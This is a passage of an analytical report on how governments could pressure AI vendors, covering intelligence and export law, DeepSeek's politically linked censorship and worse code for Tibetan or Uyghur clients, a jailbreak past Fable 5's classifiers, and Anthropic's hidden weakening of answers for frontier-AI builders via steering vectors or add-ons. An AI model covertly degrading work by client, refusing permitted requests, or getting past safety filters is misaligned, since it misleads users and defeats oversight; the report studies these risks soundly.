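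Australia's Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018 comes closer to an explicit power to alter a service. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use an ability it already has, and the attorney-general can order it to build a new one if the communications minister agrees. The help listed in the Act includes modifying the characteristics of a service and substituting one service for another. But compulsory orders must serve law enforcement or national security, and Australia's foreign intelligence service can only make voluntary requests. An order also cannot make a company build a "systemic weakness" or stop it from fixing one. That limit would probably have blocked a demand for access to everyone's backups, but it would protect a single foreign ministry much less, because the Act defines a systemic weakness as one affecting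 a whole class of technology and excludes weaknesses introduced selectively against a particular target.

### Why this order came out

Two of the *Post*'s sources were a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. Such people had reason to know and care about the order because it covered Americans' data. They might never have heard of an order to copy one African ministry's conversations.

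Gabbard's complaint was also about Americans. The pressure from Washington eased once Britain reportedly limited its demand to British users. An allied government may object strongly on behalf of its own citizens and companies but do nothing for a third country's diplomats. Britain could also influence which American officials heard Apple's side. According to two members of Congress, Britain allowed Apple to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not Congress.

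Apple could afford to withdraw a product feature and litigate for almost two years. A small vendor might not have the money, and would be less likely to get a vice president's attention. It might not even receive a notice, since companies serving fewer than 10,000 people are exempt from notices for interception and hacking. Exempt companies must still comply with warrants, which carry their own secrecy duties. A start-up that supplied AI delegates to forty foreign ministries could easily fall below that threshold, and an order to copy one ministry's conversations would not force it to withdraw anything its other customers would miss.

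The tribunal's ruling would help little if nobody had leaked the order. The judges found that confirmation would do no harm largely because the government had already revealed the order. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the home secretary produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had damaged national security. Without press reports and briefings, her case for secrecy would have been much stronger, and in 2025 the tribunal considered itself bound to accept her view unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Freedom of information law would not have helped either. In February 2026, a year after the first reports, the Information Commissioner ruled in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could still refuse to say whether it held information about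 the notice.

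## China's intelligence law and the behaviour of DeepSeek

China's main intelligence statute applies to Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights so that anyone can run them. The statute has only 32 short articles, and courts have done little to settle what they mean. Apple and the British government, by contrast, could argue over the wording of a long and detailed statute.

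### Articles 7 and 14

China's legislature passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) quickly and with little public discussion. As translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Under Article 14, agencies lawfully carrying out intelligence work "may demand" the support they need. Other translators write "request" or "require", and the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean any of the three.

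The law's penalty provisions are also vague. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work can lose their job, spend up to 15 days in detention or face criminal charges. Tanner notes that the law does not distinguish obstructing intelligence work from merely failing to help. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work, so an engineer who warned a foreign ministry about an order could be detained.

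American agencies read these articles as a general duty to assist. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 leaflet from the office that oversees US intelligence, tells companies that private organisations "must assist" China's security ministries, but warns readers not to rely on it for legal analysis. The fullest American argument is in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order by the US telecoms regulator that stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. The FCC found no apparent limit in Article 7 on the kind of help officials could demand. NTIA (2020), in a filing for the US executive branch, agreed that Chinese companies had to cooperate with "any request" to use or access their systems.

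The law can also be read more narrowly. "According to law" could mean that some other law must authorise each kind of help. Article 11 describes intelligence work as collecting and handling information about foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security or interests. Articles 8 and 19 require the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and Article 31 provides for punishing officials who exceed their powers.

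Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and founder of the website China Law Translate (The Wire China, *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry*, 2025), doubts that the law's wording deserves so much attention. In his 2024 essay "What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter", he argues that foreign critics read more into the articles than they contain, but that the narrower text gives little comfort because the security services' power does not depend on the wording.

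Experts disagree about whether the drafters narrowed the duty. An earlier draft listed enterprises and social groups among those who had to help, while the final version uses only the word "organisations". Tanner treats this as a concession, though it might not help foreign companies much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks the drafters chose a broad word so that no organisation would be left out.

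### What Huawei's lawyers said

Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and gave it to the FCC in May 2018. Zhong Lun's main claims were that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor and that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities". Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work.

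Zhong Lun also argued that the law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. China's vice-minister of foreign affairs similarly said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. Carlsson disagrees about subsidiaries. She finds nothing in the law to stop it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, and a parent company in China could tell its foreign subsidiary to cooperate. A Chinese vendor that served Kenya's trade ministry through a company in Singapore would therefore give the ministry little extra protection. China is also writing more laws that apply abroad, such as this year's Ethnic Unity and Progress Law, which covers foreign organisations accused of undermining China's unity (China Kennisnetwerk, 2026).

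Huawei then had the London firm Clifford Chance review Zhong Lun's opinion, and claimed more for the review than the firm did. The Register (2019) reported that Huawei had cited a Clifford Chance study concluding that China does not oblige vendors to plant backdoors and does not punish those who refuse. But Clifford Chance had said only that Zhong Lun's opinion "provides a sound analysis", and had stated that it was "not authorised to advise on PRC law". According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, which is very critical of Huawei, the review also carried a warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Sinopsis points out that one of the opinion's two Chinese authors belonged to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the party risk disbarment or prison.

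Huawei had some independent support from Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who submitted a statement that largely backed its position. Donald Clarke of George Washington University wrote a long reply to Zhong Lun. In remarks quoted in the blog post *Huawei*, he said that the government can put many kinds of pressure on a company, "not at all limited to criminal prosecution". In the terms used for delegates, he was saying that Zhong Lun had addressed compulsion but not leverage. The FCC similarly noted that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law had conceded that his opinion did not take political realities into account.

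Huawei's security chief, John Suffolk, told British MPs that the law's wording was "unclear", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei not bound by Chinese spy laws*. He said the Chinese government had since clarified that it did not require any company to spy. That reassurance depends on trusting the Chinese government, so a buyer worried about that government has no reason to rely on it.

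### When nobody can check the agencies

Article 27 gives people and organisations a right to report or accuse intelligence agencies that abuse their powers. Tanner thinks companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and he found no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending. When Yang asked a partner at a Chinese law firm what would happen if Huawei refused a demand, the partner said there was "no previous experience" and no route for a lawsuit. The FCC doubted that a court would help, because judges must support the party's leadership and the country's chief justice has told courts to resist the idea of judicial independence.

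The absence of any reported Chinese order to an AI company is especially weak evidence that none exists, because the Chinese press rarely exposes the security services. By contrast, journalists exposed Britain's order to Apple, and American judges have ruled both for and against Anthropic this year.

China was obtaining private messages from companies long before its 2017 intelligence law. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo, an American company operating in China, had given the authorities information about his emails. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* and Carlsson both describe the law as confirming what China already did. Carlsson thinks companies find it hard to refuse because of where power lies in China, not because of any statute.

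The intelligence law's wording still matters a little for a delegate. If Kenya's trade ministry used DeepSeek's own app, its questions would go to servers in China, and according to ODNI, the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to make data stored there accessible to the intelligence services. A leak of those questions would fit even the narrower reading of the intelligence law fairly well. Article 2 of that law says intelligence work follows President Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which includes the economy, so preparations for trade talks could easily fall within its scope.

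An order to skew an AI delegate's bargaining fits China's intelligence law less well than a demand for information does. As with Section 702, a lawyer could reasonably object that skewing a delegate collects no information and so isn't intelligence work. But the Chinese law has no list of permitted assistance, and the lawyer would have no obvious forum in which to object.

Kenya could protect itself from such a leak by running DeepSeek's published weights on a system it fully controlled, but this would not remove a bias that came from training.

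### Rules that shape Chinese models openly

Chinese law openly requires companies to shape their models politically. Under Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, AI services must "adhere to core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, endangers national security or undermines national unity. Companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities on request. The same values appear in the wider Cybersecurity Law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated that law as amended in 2025.

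A 2024 technical standard tells companies to build a bank of questions that a model should decline, and to check that it declines at least 95 per cent of them. The model may also refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not models sold only abroad. But training is expensive, and if a company trains one model for every market, users abroad will get a model trained to comply with some of China's domestic rules.

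*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) shows how such rules can enter a test. One of its multiple-choice questions concerns sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, known in English as Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a small garrison on a grounded ship. The evaluators treated one answer as correct. DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong, DeepSeek-R1 replied cautiously without choosing an option, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered correctly. DeepSeek's models lost safety marks partly for not taking the expected position on an ongoing territorial dispute.

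DeepSeek's models censor a good deal. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, through Microsoft's cloud. V3 refused, or gave a stock answer that praised China and avoided the question, much less often than R1. Most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. Since both models came from the same company under the same national rules, the rules alone cannot explain how much a model censors.

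### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, examines whether R1 wrote worse computer code when the request appeared to come from a politically sensitive client. Worse code is harder to notice than a refusal, and closer to a skew.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put each task into 121 contexts by changing a line about the client that was irrelevant to the task, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". A model's answers vary, so they sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 per model. They used R1's published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

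A second AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person checked 85 of the responses, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added context. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test. R1's code had severe flaws 27.2 per cent of the time when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

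In one example, R1 wrote sound payment code until the researchers told it that the client was a financial institution in Tibet. It then put secret values directly into the program and wrote invalid code, which it described as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up, they asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with password storage and an administrator's page, but without a check to keep strangers out. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had some flaws, but they were much milder.

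R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it happened with no outside filter running.

The Tibetan figure is less dramatic than it sounds. It comes from a single context, in which 68 of 250 responses had severe flaws, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent. Even if context made no difference, the worst of 120 contexts would look bad by chance. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, because it gave no separate rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the refusals.

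CrowdStrike also stands to gain from the story, since it sells security products and its article ends by inviting readers to try them. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The closest later work, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), trained a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on mixtures of insecure code and harmless material, but did not repeat CrowdStrike's test. The model behaved well in ordinary tests with every mixture. But when a hidden instruction set up a coding context, it gave more harmful answers to general questions, and the problem grew with the share of insecure code.

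This makes CrowdStrike's own explanation more plausible. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave one way in a narrow area changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, including bad code. *Conditional misalignment* does not prove this, because there the insecure code caused the bad answers.

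The Tibet case is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek was ordered to sabotage clients. China governs Tibet, so an industrial control system there would probably belong to a Chinese company or public body, and weak code in it would endanger China. A saboteur would also have little reason to openly refuse to help Falun Gong or to put the evidence in weights that anyone can download. CrowdStrike's result does suggest that a model can do worse work because of who the client is, without warning the client. All the tasks were coding tasks, so the result does not show whether the same happens with bargaining advice.

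### National slant in other countries' models

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The department had an interest in this result because it also promotes American technology abroad. The test measured only the repetition of Party narratives, so it could not detect a pro-American slant.

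*Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek 50 questions about geopolitics and found that each reflected the perspective of the country where its maker is based. Because the study compared only two models, it is hard to tell whether the differences come from the country or from the company's own practices.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, ran a larger and more careful test. They collected 19,712 responses in English and Mandarin, or nearly 900 per model in each language. Their main worry was that some models agree with almost anything, so they put each statement to a model twice, the second time with the countries swapped, and subtracted the second score from the first. If a model scores 2 for agreeing that America is more to blame than China for some dispute, and 2 again for agreeing that China is more to blame than America,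 the result is zero, and the model is agreeable but not biased. A model that agrees with the first statement and rejects the second scores 2 minus −2, or 4, which shows a lean towards China.

The maker's country, the language of the question and its subject had effects of about the same size. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin. Kenyan officials who used an American delegate to draft proposals in Mandarin might therefore get a slightly different view of the dispute than colleagues who worked in English, even if no one in Washington or Beijing had intervened.

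A model's country of origin does not reliably predict which policies it recommends, either. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested five American models, one Chinese model and one French model on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios. The Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did two other American models, from Google and Meta. All seven treated some countries differently, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. AI companies have since replaced these models, so the rankings are probably out of date.

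A slant can come from sources other than a government. Uren compares DeepSeek with Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's company. In 2025, Grok kept producing answers that rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

### An ordered tilt and a trained slant

A slant that a model picks up in training can harm a buyer as much as a deliberate skew. Suppose Philippine negotiators used a Chinese model to prepare for talks on Second Thomas Shoal. If the model had learned in training to treat the shoal as Chinese, it might understate the value to the Philippines of walking away, even if no Chinese official knew about the talks.

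But they would have a fair chance of anticipating this, because the content rules are public and the sensitive subjects are well known. A bias in published weights is also the same for every customer and persists until someone changes the weights. The Philippines could use a different model for anything concerning the South China Sea and keep the Chinese one for routine work.

A secret order to the vendor of a hosted model could target one ministry for one week, on any subject, including a railway loan on which the model had never shown a slant. Studies of slant are therefore weak evidence about the risk of such an order. A model that scores as neutral could still be made to give one customer slanted advice, while one with a strong slant on Taiwan may give Kenya unbiased advice about a loan.

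Deliberate skew can be hard to distinguish afterwards from an accident of training. German intelligence wanted the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines to pass as mistakes, and a vendor caught skewing advice on a sensitive subject could likewise blame the model's training. Officials might not need a secret order, because Chinese AI companies already have to keep their models within political limits. A regulator could add a foreign dispute to the list of sensitive subjects and let the companies retrain their models as routine compliance.

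## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and Anthropic changed one of them before bringing it back. China's content rules, by contrast, shape a model before customers see it. US officials said they were worried about hacking, and nothing in the public record connects the episode to a negotiation between states.

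### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added filters called *classifiers* to block requests about topics such as hacking or dangerous biology.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite the filters (a *jailbreak*). Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. Officials then had a series of tense calls with Dario Amodei. A White House official later described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

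At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but would obey it.

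The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

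Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. He adds that Pete Hegseth, whose department had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, celebrated the order. Officials may have sincerely feared the jailbreak and also been glad to punish the company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered, and foreign buyers would have the same difficulty with any later order.

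On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

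Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the licence requirement. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department could bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

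Few officials needed to agree to the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to.

### Whether using a model is an export

US export controls cover goods, software and technology, which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. It can publish a rule or send one company an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter's requirement applies immediately and without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are confidential, but Anthropic announced the June 2026 letter within hours and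 Bloomberg published the text four days later.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on *deemed exports*. Under this rule, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting them to Brazil.

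Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

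The harder legal problem is that a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the weights and code stay under the vendor's control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

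Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. If distillation lets a foreign company extract what the model can do, giving that company access might amount to giving it the technology. However, the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat laborious extraction as an export for AI models but not for ordinary programs.

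Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but justifying a ban on all foreign access would also require showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. Model weights fit the export rules best, but a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not customers in Nairobi or Paris.

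An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick lifted the order a week later. The legal doubts did not help customers in the meantime, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court challenge takes much longer. Under a similar order, a delegation in the last week of talks would lose its AI delegate even if a judge later found the order unlawful.

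BIS has since issued a formal rule on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Because the rule regulates hardware, it does not settle whether using a model is an export. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. A Brazilian ministry that wanted new chips to run its own delegate might therefore need Washington's approval for the chips too.

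### What changed in Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new classifier while working closely with the government, and says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic also promised the government closer involvement in later releases. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside government testers. It will also quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside computing power for government research.

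Lutnick's letter of 12 June compelled a withdrawal but did not tell Anthropic to retrain anything. Anthropic added the new filter during the effort to end that withdrawal. It maintained that the technique allowed only routine defensive work but blocked it anyway, so the filter looks a good deal like a condition for getting Fable back. An order to change the model under the Defense Production Act would have raised difficult questions about new products and compelled speech. By using the export rules, officials got a changed model without having to answer them. The change also made the assistant slightly more obstructive for people with no part in the Washington dispute, such as a programmer in Kenya debugging a payroll system.

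This is good evidence that a state can pressure a vendor into changing a hosted model for buyers worldwide in less than three weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the state could get the vendor to skew a model secretly. Anthropic published an account of the change, applied it to all Fable users and notified each person it affected. The change did not single out any foreign government, and Anthropic could defend the filter to its customers as a safety measure. An instruction to understate Kenya's walk-away value would have to stay hidden from Kenya, and the vendor would have no respectable explanation if it were discovered.

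The episode is slightly relevant to leaks. When Anthropic launched Fable, before any order, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The promise to report malicious activity should not cover ordinary preparation for trade talks, because that isn't malicious. But a vendor that keeps conversations for a month would have them to hand over if it received a Section 702 directive.

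### The silent weakening of answers

Fable 5 had launched with another restriction, which no government ordered. Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies' work on advanced AI, so it made Fable less useful to people building such systems and did not tell them when it did so. It disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page *system card*, the safety document that accompanies a release.

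Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage. For hacking and biology, Fable visibly handed the request to another model. For frontier AI development, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable itself would go on answering, less effectively. Anthropic named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads before it answers, much like the hidden instructions that vendors already use.
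- Steering vectors act on the model while it works. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding a chosen pattern to those numbers can strengthen or weaken a particular tendency.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often an add-on, and leaves the rest of the model alone. A vendor can use the add-on for some requests and not for others.

A vendor could train a bias into a small add-on to a hosted model after the talks begin and apply it only to the relevant conversations, so it would not have to guess which talks will matter.

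Anthropic expected the reduced help with frontier AI to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than one in 1,000 organisations. According to the original wording in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it expected almost no other change in Fable's behaviour.

The backlash began within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers who normally side with Anthropic on safety objected too. Within two days the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, with flagged requests going openly to Opus 4.8.

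*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and ready sooner. Officials who wanted to skew a delegate would find secrecy convenient for the same reason.

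A leading vendor has built selective, undisclosed weakening into a product for the general public, which shows that it is technically possible with a hosted model. How well it would work on bargaining advice is less clear. Anthropic selected requests by subject, not by customer, and the passages quoted do not measure how much worse the answers became. Vaguer help with a training system is also easier to produce than confident, well-argued advice to accept 50 units instead of 60. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user might have noticed.

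People learned about the weakening because Anthropic published it, and none of these accounts describes anyone discovering it by using Fable. It affected little traffic and the company soon reversed it, so few people had much chance to find it themselves. Customers do sometimes notice undisclosed changes. Goldman recalls that earlier in the year developers complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. But programmers can run their code to see whether it works, while a ministry has no such test for advice about what the other side will accept.

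In the same system card, Anthropic considers whether a model with flawed goals of its own might undermine decisions inside major governments. The company thinks users would be fairly likely to notice this from the model's visible reasoning or "inexplicable recommendations", but rates this as only a weak protection. Skewed recommendations would not look inexplicable if the delegate explained them as ordinary caution.

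If a government had ordered the weakening and imposed secrecy, the paragraph in the system card would presumably never have appeared. But the outcry showed vendors how customers react when they learn that a product has been deliberately weakened. A company that expected a similar reaction from forty foreign ministries would have a strong commercial reason to fight such an order.

### Reactions abroad

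Foreign politicians paid far more attention to the shutdown than to the silent weakening. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

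Their governments had begun to worry before 12 June. The European Commission had proposed a package to build up Europe's own chips, AI and cloud services earlier that month, and Canada had published an AI strategy that promised more sovereignty. The order strengthened the case for these plans, though Europe and Canada still had no model of their own as good as Fable.

Some buyers may turn to China instead. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially those with published weights, could be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warned that once officials had used an export order in this way, any later administration could do the same.

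The government did not always need an export order to restrict a model's release. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied anyway, having seen the order imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier.

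### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The June order withdrew two products from everyone, whereas American sanctions can cut one named person off from ordinary services. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and the government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies then risked penalties if they provided him with services.

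In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official, but denied ever stopping or suspending services to the court itself. Public accounts do not establish whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision to disconnect him. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, which was developed for the German government.

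A state could sanction a foreign country's chief negotiator the way Khan was sanctioned, and the vendor might have to close that person's account while the rest of the ministry kept theirs. Khan was a prosecutor, and losing an email account matters less than losing an adviser. Sanctions have a firmer legal basis than the Fable order had, because they can directly prohibit services. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It adds that Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions statute, which might cover an AI model's answers.

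### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. According to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry", a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The draft would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that companies could still export most AI technology freely.

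Unlike Lutnick's letter, the Chinese draft does not treat remote access as an export. If Kenya's trade ministry used a Chinese model over the internet, the proposed controls would not give Beijing a reason to cut it off. But if a Chinese vendor had agreed to install a restricted model in a Nairobi data centre, Chinese officials could delay the licence while the two countries negotiated a railway loan. China could still press the vendor informally in either case.

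The draft exempts technology that is already public, so Kenya could keep using weights it had downloaded. Later open releases would go through a simplified licensing process that officials would still control. The rules are not final, but ChinaTalk reports in "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

### A threat in the middle of talks

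Suppose Kenya relies on an American vendor's hosted model while negotiating with the United States, and losing the model would again set Kenya back 8 units. An American official who threatened to cut off access could extract a concession worth up to 8 units, but only if the Kenyans believed the threat and expected the concession to end it.

The United States could gain concessions without making an explicit threat. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, and any foreign ministry can read about it in the press. If Kenyan officials think there is a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut them off during a quarrel, their expected loss is 2 units, and they could rationally give up as much as 2 units to keep relations friendly.

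The loss would probably grow as the talks went on. In the first week a team can easily move to another model. By the last week the delegate may hold months of drafts, and the officials who once did that work by hand may have moved to other jobs. A threat just before a deadline would therefore give more leverage than the same threat at the start.

A repeat of the June order, however, might do a negotiating team very little harm, because Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. According to the system card, Fable 5 has an Elo rating of 1932 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, and Opus 4.8 has a rating of 1890. That 42-point gap means Fable would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. A delegation that had to go back to the older model for 18 days would have been somewhat annoyed and might have produced slightly worse drafts. Losing every model from American vendors would be far more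 serious.

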